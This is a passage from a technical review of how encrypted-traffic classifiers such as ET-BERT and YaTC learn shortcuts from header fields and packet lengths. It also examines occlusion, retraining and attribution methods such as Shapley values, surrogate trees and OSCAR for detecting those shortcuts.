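The individual results behind these averages vary widely. When ET-BERT was given the first 640 bytes of a flow from CipherSpectrum, randomising these fields lowered its score from 0.96 to 0.10, which is no better than guessing. On single packets from CSTNET-TLS1.3, its score only fell from 0.99 to 0.97, probably because packets from the same connection could appear in both the training and test data, and their sequence numbers still linked them.

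For the remaining header fields, Wickramasinghe and colleagues used the score after randomising addresses and ports as the baseline. They had noticed that addresses can overshadow everything else, so a model that still has them may never learn to use other fields. They tested only the six designs in which one connection can supply several samples.

| Fields randomised | ET-BERT | YaTC |
|---|---|---|
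| Addresses and ports | 0.63 | 0.60 |
| Also IP identification number, IP checksum, sequence and acknowledgement numbers | 0.57 | 0.55 |
| Also window size and TCP options, including timestamps (but not the fields in the row above) | 0.57 | 0.56 |
| All of these | 0.49 | 0.49 |

Even with all these fields randomised, both models were right almost five times as often as they would have been by guessing. The models still had packet sizes, the time to live, the TCP flags and other information, but these runs do not show which of them mattered.

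Hiding the server name had little effect when Wickramasinghe and colleagues tested it on CipherSpectrum with inputs taken from the start of a connection. YaTC's score fell from 0.44 to 0.38 and ET-BERT's from 0.17 to 0.16. The name comes early in Firefox's opening message and later in Chromium's, so inputs limited to a fixed number of bytes often cut it off. ET-BERT's inputs were much shorter than YaTC's and probably rarely included it. The result therefore doesn't show that hiding the name would have little effect on classifiers that use longer inputs.

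The twelve designs were partly the researchers' own, so they also tested both models with each model's original preprocessing. When they randomised all the suspect fields, average accuracy fell from 0.91 to 0.59 for ET-BERT and from 0.93 to 0.68 for YaTC. The shortcuts therefore did not come from the new designs.

### Three versions of the same payload

Wickramasinghe and colleagues then tested directly whether these models can find patterns in ciphertext. They overwrote the headers and all other readable bytes with zeros, leaving only the encrypted payload. They excluded designs whose input starts at the beginning of a connection, because the handshake packets there contain readable bytes. They trained each model twelve times on each of three versions of the payload.

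| Payload bytes | What can still differ between classes | ET-BERT | YaTC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real ciphertext | Length, and any patterns in the ciphertext | 0.12 | 0.30 |
| The same constant in every byte | Length | 0.12 | 0.39 |
| Random bytes | Length | 0.12 | 0.30 |

The most important comparison is between real ciphertext and random bytes. The random bytes were unrelated to the class, so a model could learn only from their length. If the ciphertext contained usable patterns, it should have given a higher score. In all 24 pairs of runs, the two scores differed by no more than 0.02, as expected from the security guarantee for modern ciphers.

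The test with a constant payload shows that length is enough for YaTC to do better than guessing, because the payloads differed only in where they ended. Wickramasinghe and colleagues set every bit of the payload to 1, which kept it distinct from the zero padding after it. If they had used zeros, the payload would have merged with the padding and the length would have disappeared. Accuracy would then have dropped to about 0.10, and somebody could have mistaken the drop for evidence of patterns in the ciphertext.

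Wickramasinghe and colleagues explain that YaTC did better with a constant than with the real data because ciphertext acts as noise, and removing it makes the lengths easier to learn. Two payloads of the same length look identical when filled with a constant, but their ciphertexts differ in almost every byte, and the network has to learn that none of these differences matter. In CSTNET-TLS1.3, it had only 400 connections per class to learn this from, and it could also memorise random bytes to no benefit.

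ET-BERT also did better without the payload in some runs. When its input was the first 640 bytes of a flow from CSTNET-TLS1.3, with addresses and ports already randomised, replacing the payload with zeros raised its accuracy from 0.50 to 0.68. Removing noise may not be the only reason for the gain, since the researchers also padded the payloads to a uniform length, which put later headers in fixed positions. Either way, a model can do better without part of its input, so a rise in accuracy after an occlusion is not necessarily a mistake.

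ET-BERT stayed near 0.12 in all three versions, so it did not learn even from length. Wickramasinghe and colleagues attribute this to its treating traffic as a sequence of tokens without explicit packet boundaries. A simpler explanation is that its inputs were too short. It received 128 bytes of a single packet, compared with 1,600 for YaTC, so all payloads that filled those 128 bytes looked the same length. YaTC's results fit this explanation. With constant payloads, it scored 0.39 to 0.50 when it read 1,600 bytes from five packets together, but 0.33 to 0.37 when it read the first 320 bytes of each.

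These results don't prove that no model could find a pattern, but there seems to be little reason to still expect one. Two models whose developers had claimed to exploit such patterns found none, and according to the theory, no efficient model should find any.

The test works only if the researcher separates the ciphertext from the readable parts of the payload. When Liu and colleagues randomised the whole payload of a flow's first five packets, accuracy on CSTNET-TLS1.3 fell by about 30 points. Their shuffling experiment showed that nearly all of the loss came from the readable handshake in the first packet, so the drop is not strong evidence for patterns in the ciphertext. They also found that the mutual information between nearby bytes was close to zero in the ciphertext and much higher in the readable fields.

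### Changing the test data only, or training again

A test-only change alters the test data but not the training data. Matched retraining alters both in the same way and trains the model again. A test-only change takes much less compute and examines the suspect model itself, but the model may fail because it has never seen such inputs, even if they still contain all the information needed to classify them.

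This effect can be large in image recognition. In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) trained a network on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. It classified 76.68% of unaltered pictures correctly. When they replaced a random 90% of the pixels in the test pictures with the average colour, accuracy fell to 0.5%. New networks trained on pictures altered in the same way reached 63.53%. The remaining 10% of the pixels therefore contained enough information to classify most of the pictures, but the original network could not use it.

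Hooker and colleagues wanted to check attribution methods, which score how much each part of an input contributed to a prediction. Their procedure, called remove-and-retrain, removes the parts that a method rates highest, trains a new network and measures how far accuracy drops. They tested the idea on artificial data with 16 features, of which only the first four depended on the label. They generated each sample x and its label y as

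x = a × z/10 + d × η + ε/10, with y = 1 if z > 0 and 0 otherwise.

Here z, η and ε are random, and a and d are fixed lists of 16 numbers. Only the first four entries of a are nonzero, so only the first four features contain z. Features were then removed in the worst possible order, starting with the twelve that do not contain z. Accuracy fell quickly without retraining, but with retraining it did not fall until all twelve were gone.

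The formula suggests that the useless features seemed important because the disturbance η affects all 16 features, so a model can estimate it from the twelve that lack z and subtract it from the other four. Blanking out those twelve makes a fixed model subtract the wrong amount, but a model retrained without them can cancel η using the remaining four.

*Shortcut in Generalization* compares the two kinds of change on network traffic by replacing all IP addresses with zeros, first in the test data alone and then in both the training and test data. It tests ET-BERT on single packets from CSTNET-TLS1.3, and YaTC and NetMamba on flows from USTC-TFC2016. The figures are macro-F1 scores in per cent.

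| Model | Original data | Zeros in test data only | Zeros in training and test data |
|---|---|---|---|
| ET-BERT | 82.4 | 4.3 | 35.3 |
| YaTC | 99.4 | 88.4 | 99.5 |
| NetMamba | 99.4 | 86.4 | 99.4 |

YaTC and NetMamba recovered completely after retraining. The paper concludes that their drops in the test-only condition mostly reflect the mismatch between training and test data. The recovery shows that the models don't need addresses, but the paper's conclusion is less convincing about what the original models used, because retraining also lets a model replace one cue with another.

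The same researchers also gave each flow a new pair of addresses, again in the test data only. YaTC then scored 89.0%, almost the same as with zeros. If the new addresses looked like ordinary ones, strange-looking zeros cannot explain the drop. The original YaTC probably relied on addresses to some extent, although it did not need to. It also had plenty of other information to use, since most sessions in USTC-TFC2016 are unencrypted.

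ET-BERT recovered 31 points but remained 47.1 points below its original score. The paper suggests this may be because zeroing the addresses removed information that nothing else in the packet could replace, because the altered packets were a poor fit for what ET-BERT learned in pre-training, or both.

Other evidence favours loss of information as the explanation. Zhao and colleagues' random forest, which has no pre-training, also lost about half its score on this dataset without addresses. Wang and colleagues point out that ET-BERT's usual preprocessing leaves out the IP header, so real addresses should be as unfamiliar to the pre-trained model as zeros. Training ET-BERT from random weights, with and without addresses, would distinguish between the two explanations.

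Using both methods reveals more than using either alone. If a test-only change causes a large drop in performance and retraining removes it, other cues are sufficient, and the original model either used the changed part or was disrupted by the replacement. Trying several kinds of replacement helps to distinguish these two explanations. If the drop remains after retraining, the part probably contained information that the rest of the input lacks. For a quick check, a replacement that looks like normal data, such as Zhao and colleagues' random sequence numbers, reduces the risk of mismatch.

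Some researchers measure a model's internal response instead of its accuracy. *Demystifying Network Foundation Models* (2025) describes altering protocol fields and comparing a model's embeddings before and after. A large change indicates that the embedding encodes the field. A large change does not establish that the field affects the answer, because the classifier on top may ignore that information. The comparison also does not distinguish a useful field from a shortcut.

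### Cues that hide one another

A field can predict the label very well and still have no effect when an evaluator removes it, because another field contains the same information. The researchers behind *Shortcut in Generalization* measured three properties of packet fields, using a simple linear classifier for the last two:

- Importance stability is how often a field came in the top five out of 22. They ranked the fields with four methods and three random seeds each, which gave twelve rankings.
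- Removal effect is the loss in macro-F1 after removing the field and retraining.
- Split sensitivity applies to a classifier that reads only this one field. It is the difference in macro-F1 between a random split of packets and a split that keeps flows together.

The three measures often gave conflicting results. On CSTNET-TLS1.3, the source address was in the top five in 92% of the rankings, and removing it lowered the score by 22.4 points. The destination address was in the top five in 67%, yet removing it raised the score by 0.4 points. On ISCXVPN2016, the destination port had a split sensitivity of 48.0 points but a removal effect of only 0.1. A classifier that used only this port must therefore have scored at least 48% under the random split, although removing the port from a classifier that used all the fields barely changed its score.

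If both measurements used a random split of packets, redundancy is the likely explanation. The port a client picks for a connection identifies the flow, but so do the sequence numbers and, often, the pair of addresses. Suppose three fields each identify the flow perfectly and labels are coin flips, as in the earlier lookup table example. A classifier scores 100% as long as it has at least one of the fields, and 50% without any. An evaluator who removes one field at a time would see no drop in accuracy and wrongly conclude that the model uses none of them.

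Wickramasinghe and colleagues' results on single packets from CSTNET-TLS1.3 show the same pattern in real data.

| Fields randomised | ET-BERT | YaTC |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| Addresses and ports | 0.97 | 0.90 |
| Addresses, ports, sequence and acknowledgement numbers, IP identification number, IP checksum | 0.96 | 0.86 |
| Addresses, ports, window size, TCP options | 0.94 | 0.86 |
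| All of these | 0.83 | 0.69 |

Compared with its score without addresses and ports, ET-BERT lost 1 point when the sequence numbers and related fields were randomised, 3 points when the window size and TCP options were randomised, and 14 when both groups were. YaTC lost 4 points from each change alone and 21 from both together. Adding up the separate losses would therefore badly underestimate how much these fields matter together. They also matter more together in this case than on average across the six designs, probably because any of them can link single packets from the same connection.

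Redundancy is even stronger in images, where neighbouring pixels are often nearly identical. Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, removed half of each picture in a collection of bird photographs and trained new networks on what was left. Accuracy was 71.0% when they removed single pixels at random and 28.2% when they removed the same amount as one random rectangle. With 90% removed, the figures were 62.0% and 5.3%. Both methods chose pixels without regard to their importance to the model, so a larger drop in accuracy does not prove that the evaluator found a more important part of the image. Two occlusions are comparable only if they remove regions of similar size and shape.

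An evaluator cannot solve this by trying every combination, because 22 fields have about 4.2 million subsets. A more practical method is to group fields by what they could reveal and remove a whole group at once, such as all the fields that identify a flow. Another is to start with a stripped input and add one field at a time. In the example with three perfect identifiers, adding any one of them would raise the score from 50% to 100%.

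Cues that work only in combination have the opposite effect. In the earlier example of two laptops swapped at noon, removing either the laptop or the time of day lowers the accuracy of a classifier that uses both from 100% to 50%. Occlusion therefore easily finds a combination that BiasSeeker's ranking would miss, if the model has learned it.

### Fresh keys, random plaintext and equal lengths

Encrypted inputs allow some replacements that photographs and text do not. An evaluator who has the plaintext, or can decrypt the traffic with saved keys, can encrypt the same content again under a fresh random key and nonce. This changes only the ciphertext and leaves all headers, lengths and times the same. The evaluator can also destroy the content by replacing the plaintext with random data of the same length and encrypting it with the same software.

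Changing only the test data gives an unusually clean test in these cases. With the ciphers used in TLS 1.3, old and new ciphertext both look random, so the new ciphertext should not be out of distribution for a model trained on the old. The same applies to replacing ciphertext with random bytes, which requires no keys or plaintext. The three-way payload test used matched retraining, so it measured whether a newly trained model could learn anything from the ciphertext. Substituting random bytes in the test data alone would show whether an existing model relies on the ciphertext.

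None of the traffic studies discussed so far re-encrypted recorded plaintext, so the interpretations below are deduced from how encryption works. They assume that only the ciphertext changes, and only in the test data.

| Replacement | If the score stays the same | If the score falls |
|---|---|---|
| The same plaintext under a fresh key and nonce | The model does not depend on the exact ciphertext bytes | The model memorised ciphertext, which suggests duplicate packets or a reused key or nonce |
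| Random plaintext of the same length under a fresh key and nonce | The content plays no part, so the model uses lengths or other visible metadata | The model uses the content, the exact ciphertext bytes, or both |

The most interesting result would be a score that stays high with a fresh key but falls with random plaintext, because it would mean that structure in the plaintext remains detectable after encryption. This could happen with ECB mode, where identical plaintext blocks produce identical ciphertext blocks under any key. A more mundane explanation, which an evaluator should check first, is that part of the supposed ciphertext was never encrypted.

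If the software compresses data before encrypting it, random plaintext would produce a longer ciphertext than the original plaintext, because random data hardly compresses. The evaluator then has to match the length after compression so that the test changes only the content.

The closest published experiment changed how two machines agree on a key, which also changed the size of the handshake. In *The Colossus with Feet of Clay*, Li, Meng and colleagues (2026) recorded 120 visits to each of 195 websites with a traditional key exchange and another 120 with a newer hybrid one designed to resist quantum computers. They alternated between the two and kept the client and location fixed. The data sent after the handshake is encrypted the same way in both cases.

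When Li and colleagues trained and tested the models on traffic with the same kind of key exchange, ET-BERT was 93.2% accurate on traditional traffic and 93.3% on hybrid traffic, and YaTC was 100.0% and 99.9% accurate. But when they trained on traditional traffic and tested on hybrid traffic, ET-BERT's accuracy fell to 62.6% and YaTC's to 35.8%. The accuracy of CUMUL, an older method based on the running total of packet lengths, fell from 77.3% to 19.2%.

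Larger handshake messages could explain these drops without any ciphertext patterns. The client's part of the key exchange grows from 32 to 1,216 bytes and the server's from 32 to 1,120. Wickramasinghe and colleagues put the client's opening message at around 600 bytes, so an extra 1,184 bytes would push it past what one packet usually carries. The message would then take two packets, and every later packet would move back one position. A model that relies on features of the third or fourth packet can therefore fail even though the website has not changed. Anyone who re-encrypts traffic under a fresh key should keep the key exchange method and all handshake sizes the same.

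The experiment also did not hold the plaintext constant, because each visit fetched the page again. It shows that models depend on the layout of a connection, but it cannot show whether they depend on the particular ciphertext bytes.

Padding all inputs to equal length tests how much signal remains in the payload. Padding each encrypted record is not enough if the number of records still differs between classes, so the evaluator also has to equalise the number of packets or analyse one packet at a time. Random padding would only make the lengths less informative, as Microsoft's fix for chatbot traffic did. The evaluator also has to retrain the model, because one trained on varied lengths may perform poorly on uniform ones even if it could do the task without using length.

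If the score falls to chance after padding and retraining, length was the only cue the model could use. If it stays high, the evaluator should look for another cue, such as timing or an address. A drop is evidence against a claim that the model detects patterns in the ciphertext, but not against a claim about traffic analysis.

Wickramasinghe and colleagues tested a weaker version of this by cutting off part of the constant-filled payload and replacing it with padding. YaTC's average accuracy fell from 0.39 to 0.35 with a quarter cut off, and to 0.31 with half cut off. It probably stayed above 0.10 because payloads that ended before the cut kept their original lengths.

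## Explaining what the model uses

Occlusion requires choosing which part of the input to change, and a 1,500-byte packet has too many parts to choose from. Attribution can narrow the choice by scoring how much each part contributed to a prediction. The scores form a heatmap when laid over an image. Attribution needs no retraining and may reveal a cue that nobody had thought to test. It can also highlight the wrong part of the input, which is hard to notice when the input is unreadable.

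### Gradients, perturbation and Shapley values

The simplest attribution method uses the gradient, which measures how quickly the score for a class changes with a small change in one input value. In *Explaining Deep Learning Models for Per-packet Encrypted Network Traffic Classification*, Garcia, Bartlett and colleagues compute it for every byte of a packet. Perturbation methods instead occlude part of a single input and record how much the score changes. The Shapley value of a part of the input, a measure from game theory, is the average amount the score rises when that part is restored. The average is taken over every possible order of restoring the parts one at a time, starting from an input with every part blanked out.

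These methods can disagree even on a tiny model. Suppose a model scores packets as "video" using two cues. The first, a, is 1 if the address belongs to a known video server. The second, s, is 1 if the sequence number is close to one from a video connection in the training data. Either cue is enough:

f(a, s) = a + s − a × s.

A packet with both cues scores 1. The gradient for the address is 1 − s, which is 0 here because s is 1 when the sequence number is present. Removing only the address leaves the score at 1, so perturbation also gives 0. The same holds for the sequence number, so both methods assign 0 to both cues, even though removing both would drop the score to 0. The Shapley value is more informative because it averages over the order in which the cues are restored. Restoring the address first raises the score from 0 to 1, and restoring it second adds nothing, so its average contribution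 is 0.5.

Di Monda, Nascita and colleagues, in *Analyzing the Impact of Encryption on Traffic Classification through Explainable AI*, use a method called integrated gradients. It follows a straight line from a baseline input x′, such as all zeros, to the real input x, and averages the gradients along the way. If p is the model's score, part m receives

(x_m − x′_m) × ∫₀¹ ∂p(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂x_m dα.

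The attributions for all parts add up to p(x) − p(x′). In the example, both cues equal α at each point on the line, so the gradient for the address is 1 − α, which averages 0.5 over the line.

A second model might need both cues, with f(a, s) = a × s. The table compares the attribution each method assigns to each cue when both are present.

| Model | Gradient | Score lost without this cue | Integrated gradients | Shapley value |
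|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either cue is enough | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Both cues are needed | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Gradients and single perturbations miss redundant cues. Integrated gradients and Shapley values detect them, but assign the same attributions to two models that would behave very differently if the address changed.

The baseline also affects the attributions. Integrated gradients multiply by x_m − x′_m, the difference between the input and the baseline, so any part of the input that equals the baseline gets an attribution of exactly 0. Di Monda and colleagues use a baseline of all zeros. In Sharma and colleagues' early data, a protocol number of 0 revealed the class. With an all-zero baseline, integrated gradients would give that field an attribution of 0 in exactly the samples where it revealed the class.

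Shapley values also need a replacement for each missing part, and they take a lot of computation. Even ten parts can be added back in 3.6 million different orders, so software usually samples some of them. Scoring a few dozen named fields is far more practical than scoring 1,500 bytes.

### The photographer's tag

The best-known shortcut found by attribution is a photographer's tag on pictures of horses, which Sebastian Lapuschkin and colleagues described in 2019. They examined an image classifier that recognised horses well after training on PASCAL VOC 2007, a standard collection of photographs. Their heatmaps showed that for some pictures it relied on a line of text in the corner naming the source. About a fifth of the horse pictures had this tag. The test pictures came from the same collection, so the shortcut was not visible in the test accuracy.

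Finding this by looking at heatmaps one at a time would have taken patience and luck. Lapuschkin and colleagues shrank the heatmaps for one class to a common size and grouped similar ones with a clustering algorithm. For horses, this produced four groups. In one, the heatmaps highlighted a horse and rider, and in another, hurdles and other riding equipment. In the other two, they highlighted the tag, with one group for upright pictures and one for wide pictures. A person then had to inspect only a few examples from each group.

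They also tested the explanation by editing pictures. When they removed the tag from a picture of a horse, the classifier no longer recognised the horse, and when they pasted the tag onto a picture of a car, it classified the picture as a horse. These edits are much stronger evidence than the heatmaps. Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues (2025) note in *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space* that the clustering needed no prior knowledge of the cue but provides no statistical test.

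Clustering heatmaps should also work on packets, provided each position means the same thing in every sample. But someone still has to recognise what the heatmaps in each group have in common, and this is harder with packets than with a photographer's tag, which anyone can read. If the heatmaps all highlight bytes 24 to 27, for example, someone has to work out that those bytes hold the sequence number.

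### Surrogate trees

A surrogate is a simple model trained to imitate a complicated one. In *AI/ML for Network Security*, Jacobs, Beltiukov and colleagues (2022) present Trustee, a tool that takes a trained model and its training data and returns a surrogate decision tree with a report on possible problems. They used it on published models to find shortcuts, other spurious correlations, and weaknesses on data unlike the training set.

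To fit a surrogate, the evaluator runs inputs through the original model and trains the tree on the model's answers, not on the true labels. Fidelity measures how often the tree's answers match the model's on held-out inputs. It differs from accuracy because a surrogate can have 99% fidelity to a model that is right only 80% of the time, and it would reproduce nearly all of that model's mistakes.

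Suppose a model labels 1,000 connections, 900 as harmless and 100 as attacks. A tree that labels every connection harmless has a fidelity of 90%, so fidelity needs to be compared with a baseline, just as accuracy does. Now suppose a tree with a single test, whether the time to live is above 64, agrees with the model on 990 connections. This is a warning sign, because one header field that has little to do with attacks is enough to reproduce almost all of the model's labels on this data.

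The tree's use of the time to live does not prove that the model uses that field. If attacks also had unusual window sizes in this data, the model could be using the window size while the tree splits on the time to live because it fits slightly better. To tell which field the model uses, the evaluator would need connections where only one of the two fields has a value typical of attacks. The tree's high fidelity on the recorded data is little evidence that it would match the model on such connections.

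The tree also has to be small enough to read. When Garcia and colleagues trained decision trees directly on about 80 flow features of the ISCXVPN2016 data, the trees were often very complex. If a surrogate tree needs hundreds of splits to match a neural network, it is also too complex to read. Pruning makes it readable but usually lowers its fidelity, and the discarded branches may contain a shortcut that affects only a rare class.

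### From byte positions to named fields

A heatmap over a photograph is useful because the viewer can recognize what it highlights, whether that is the horse or the tag. A bright spot on ciphertext or scrambled pixels means nothing to a viewer, so the evaluator first has to match positions to named parts of the input. If the pixels were scrambled with a known rearrangement, reversing it on the heatmap lines the heatmap up with the original image. Packet headers have a published layout that identifies each field. In ciphertext, an observer can't look up the meaning of an individual byte, so the best available name is usually something like "the third encrypted record".

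Garcia and colleagues laid their heatmaps over a grid of bytes, sixteen to a row, the way network engineers usually view packets. Their convolutional network read up to 1,500 bytes of a packet, with the IP addresses set to zero. In one example, it classified an email packet as a file transfer with 99% confidence. The strongest attributions were on the zeroed addresses, and the first byte after the removed Ethernet header also stood out. Garcia and colleagues suggest that the model may have learned to respond to the zeros. They identify that first byte as a congestion signal, which would reflect the state of the network rather than the application.

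Neither interpretation is convincing. The addresses were zero in every packet, so they could not help distinguish email from file transfers. A gradient measures how the model's output responds to a change in the input, and nothing in training pushes the model to suppress its response to changes that never occur in the data. The first byte of an IPv4 header holds the version and header length, and the congestion signal is in the second byte. If the heatmap really highlighted the first byte, it highlighted another value that is almost always the same.

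Garcia and colleagues then shortened the input from 1,500 to 60 bytes and retrained. Average F1 rose slightly, by a factor of 1.02 for types of traffic and 1.04 for applications, and the smaller models ran 22 and 34 times faster. Results varied between classes, with F1 falling from 0.37 to 0.32 for chat outside a VPN and rising from 0.72 to 0.88 for chat inside one.

They conclude that the models attributed importance only to headers, but their own heatmaps for applications also show some weight on the payload. An IP header and a TCP header without options take up 40 of the 60 bytes, which leaves room for 20 bytes of payload. The experiment shows that most of the payload was unnecessary, but it doesn't rule out that the first few bytes helped.

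*Beyond Measurement Metrics*, which also covers ISCXVPN2016, reports that only the initial bytes of the payload consistently contribute to predictions. It attributes the low scores of the other bytes to encryption, which should make them look like noise. The initial bytes may be useful because they are unencrypted. A TLS record starts with five unencrypted bytes that give its type, version and length, and most sessions in this dataset were not encrypted with TLS anyway.

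Di Monda and colleagues studied how obscuring the server name affects explanations. Their classifier received the first 512 payload bytes of a connection, along with the sizes, directions, timing and window sizes of its first ten packets. They trained it on traffic from older mobile apps, then gave it 25 labelled connections from each of nine apps in a newer dataset. It reached a macro-F1 of 82.28%. Replacing the server name with random bytes lowered the score by 0.62 points, and padding the name field to 255 random bytes lowered it by 3.49 points.

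They attribute the larger loss to encrypting the name, but acknowledge that the padding also pushed other useful bytes past the 512-byte limit. The smaller loss is therefore the better estimate of how much the name itself contributed.

The heatmap for a Zoom connection makes the server name look important, although the classifier hardly needed it. Importance peaked at 6% around the name, the strongest region the researchers point out, and the highest positive value after masking was 2.5%. One reason for the mismatch may be that the researchers switched off the packet sizes and timing to isolate the payload, so the heatmap explains the model without information it normally has. They also divided the attributions by their sum, so the percentages are shares of a total that can change with the input. The heatmap also describes one connection, while the F1 score covers all nine apps.

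Aggregating heatmaps over many connections can hide a cue. For Webex connections with older versions of TLS, median importance was close to zero at almost every position. Di Monda and colleagues suggest that fields such as the server name appear at different positions in different connections, so no single position stands out. Adding up the scores by field before combining connections would avoid this. Aggregating absolute values also helps, because a field that scores +0.3 in half the samples and −0.3 in the other half would otherwise average zero.

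Even when an explanation correctly names the field a classifier uses, someone has to judge whether the classifier should rely on it. *Beyond Measurement Metrics* proposes a procedure for this involving both machine learning and network experts. Analysts first explore heatmaps for single packets and whole classes. They then check anything suspicious with other explanation methods, models and datasets, and ask a network expert whether the pattern makes sense. In the paper's example, the heatmaps show that a classifier recognises Spotify by its destination port. The expert identifies this as an artifact of the dataset, and the developers mask the port and retrain the classifier.

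The paper also reports an experiment that shows why heatmaps alone would not be enough. A convolutional network trained without IP addresses was 93.62% accurate. When the researchers also masked ports, sequence numbers and acknowledgement numbers in the test data, accuracy fell to 50.21%, but retraining the network without these fields raised it to 91.12%. A tree-based model that received only the two ports and the sequence number scored 93.28%. The paper concludes that much of the performance comes from shortcuts. That is very likely true of the original network, but the researchers could not have predicted from its heatmap that a retrained network would do almost as well without these fields.

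### Explanations that ignore the model

Some attribution methods produce similar heatmaps whatever the model has learned. Julius Adebayo and colleagues showed this in 2018 with two sanity checks. In the first, they replaced a trained network's weights with random values, layer by layer, and recomputed the heatmaps. In the second, they compared heatmaps from a network trained on the true labels with heatmaps from one trained on shuffled labels. A heatmap that explains what the model learned should change in both cases.

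Plain gradients passed, as did Grad-CAM, which highlights the image regions to which a network's last convolutional layer responds most strongly for a given class. Guided backpropagation, a variant of the gradient that discards negative signals, did badly because its heatmaps still traced the outlines of objects after much of the network had been randomized. These heatmaps had looked convincing because people expect a good explanation to outline the object.

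On packets, the equivalent mistake would be to trust a heatmap that highlights headers only because header bytes follow a regular pattern. The heatmap would match what experts expect but reveal nothing about the classifier. Resetting the weights and recomputing the heatmaps to check for this takes minutes. Neither Garcia and colleagues nor Di Monda and colleagues report having done it.

A method that passes the check may still not help an auditor. In 2022, Adebayo and colleagues trained models on images with known shortcuts and tested whether several kinds of explanation revealed them. The explanations were ineffective when the auditor did not already know what to look for, especially if the shortcut was hard to see, such as a slight blur in the background. Some attribution methods also made a model appear to use a shortcut when it did not.

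This is a problem for obscured inputs, where almost every cue is as hard to see as that blur. An auditor who suspects sequence numbers can add up the attributions on those four bytes and compare them with other fields, but an auditor who doesn't know about sequence numbers will only see some highlighted bytes near the start of a packet, which seems reasonable.

### Better heatmaps without better behaviour

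A model can also learn to produce reassuring heatmaps. In explanation-guided learning, people mark the part of each training image that should matter, and the training procedure penalises the model for attributions elsewhere. Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel (2026), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, tested whether this changes which evidence the model uses. They placed pictures of clothing on photographic backgrounds and added three kinds of shortcut: a coloured square in the corner, a background typical of the class, and a colour cast over the whole image. The shortcut matched the class in 95% of images in the most extreme training sets and was random in the main test.

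Two of their training methods constrained the attributions directly. They raised the share of attribution that fell on the clothing by up to 14 percentage points on average, but raised accuracy by at most 1.6 points. A simpler method, which also trained the model on pictures with everything except the clothing removed, raised accuracy by up to 4.8 points on average but improved the heatmaps less. It worked best against the squares and backgrounds, and much less well against the colour cast, which also covers the clothing.

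These accuracy gains are probably overstated, because Dembinsky and colleagues tuned the strength of each training method on the same random-shortcut test that they report. This makes the 1.6 points look even less impressive next to the 14.

They also measured whether changing the highlighted pixels affected the model's answer more than changing other pixels. This kind of fidelity did not reliably improve when accuracy or the heatmaps did. When backgrounds matched the class 95% of the time, training on isolated clothing made the model more accurate and less dependent on the background, but fidelity fell for all six explanation methods they tried. If a model relies on the coloured square, a faithful heatmap should highlight the square, even though that makes the heatmap look bad.

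Dembinsky and colleagues used small artificial images and guided the training with plain gradients, so other methods might do better. Their result is still a good reason to distrust a heatmap that somebody has optimised. If a developer penalises attributions on addresses until they disappear, the classifier may still use addresses.

### Comparing heatmaps across models

Achara and colleagues propose OSCAR, a method that replaces inspecting single heatmaps with a statistical comparison. It requires labels for a suspected cue, such as the sex of the person in a picture. It compares three models: the suspect model, a reference model trained for the same task on data where the cue is balanced across classes, and a model trained to predict the cue itself.

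For each model, OSCAR divides the heatmaps into regions and ranks the regions in every test image by importance. It then takes each region's median rank over all the images. If the suspect model relies on the cue, its ranking should resemble that of the cue predictor more than the reference model can explain. Achara and colleagues measure this with a partial correlation. If r_TS is the correlation between the suspect model and the cue predictor, and r_TB and r_SB are their correlations with the reference model, it equals

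(r_TS − r_TB × r_SB) / √[(1 − r_TB²) × (1 − r_SB²)].

If r_TS is 0.8 and the other two correlations are 0.5, the partial correlation is 0.73. If r_TS were 0.25, the partial correlation would be 0, because the resemblance to the reference model would account for all of r_TS.

Achara and colleagues tried this on hair colour in celebrity photographs, fluid around the lungs in chest X-rays, and Alzheimer's disease in brain scans. In each case, they trained the suspect model on data in which sex almost always predicted the label. For the photographs and X-rays, only 50 of 10,000 training images were exceptions. The partial correlations ranged from 0.76 to 0.97. As they added more exceptions, the correlation fell towards zero for the X-rays and became negative for the photographs.

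This is good evidence that the measure responds to the strength of a shortcut. The significance test is less convincing because it shuffles the regions as if they were independent. On a standard ResNet50, Grad-CAM produces a grid of only 7 by 7 values, which the software enlarges to cover the picture. If the enlarged heatmap is divided into hundreds of regions, most are near-copies of their neighbours, much like packets from the same flow. The p-values are therefore probably too small.

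The researchers also used the regions OSCAR identified to reduce the influence of the shortcut without retraining. They measured the lowest accuracy among the four combinations of label and sex. For one network on the celebrity photographs, it rose from 20.8% to 74.8%. When they moved the maps' values to other places, it averaged 21.1%, which is strong evidence that OSCAR had found the right regions. On X-rays, where the cue seems to be spread over the image, one network improved from 25.9% to 30.3% and the other got slightly worse.

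A model may contain information that it does not use. A simple classifier predicted sex from the internal features of the celebrity models almost equally well whether or not the training data had been balanced, with an AUC of 0.982 for the most skewed data and 0.972 for the balanced data. Finding an address or a recording's identity in a traffic model's embeddings is therefore weak evidence that the model relies on it.

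OSCAR could suit packet headers well because it needs regions that match across samples, and header fields can serve as those regions. The suspected attribute could be the recording or the client machine. But the method is still open to Adebayo and colleagues' main objection, because an auditor has to suspect a cue and have labels for it before starting.

### Searching without a suspect

In *ShortcutProbe*, Zheng, Ye and Zhang (2025) try to remove a shortcut without knowing what it is. They look for it in the model's embeddings rather than in the input. Suppose a model classifies birds as waterbirds or landbirds and relies on the background. It will misclassify some landbirds photographed over water as waterbirds. Whatever these landbirds share with the real waterbirds may be the shortcut.

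ShortcutProbe first learns a small set of directions in the embedding space. It chooses them so that the model makes the same prediction, right or wrong, from only the part of an embedding that lies along them. It then retrains the model's last layer to classify complete embeddings correctly while doing badly on the extracted parts. The table shows accuracy, in per cent, on the worst-performing combination of class and known shortcut. The middle column gives results for a simpler method that also retrains the last layer on held-out data but does not search for shortcuts.

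| Dataset | Original model | Last layer retrained | ShortcutProbe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birds on land or water | 80.3 | 90.3 | 90.8 |
| Hair colour of celebrities | 45.6 | 72.2 | 83.4 |
| Chest X-rays | 22.0 | 72.7 | 75.0 |

Most of ShortcutProbe's improvement on birds and X-rays came from retraining the last layer, which didn't require finding a shortcut. The additional gain was large only on the celebrity photographs. Zheng and colleagues report that the method still helped with random directions in place of learned ones. ShortcutProbe is a promising way to make a model more robust, but an improved score is weak evidence that the method found the shortcut.

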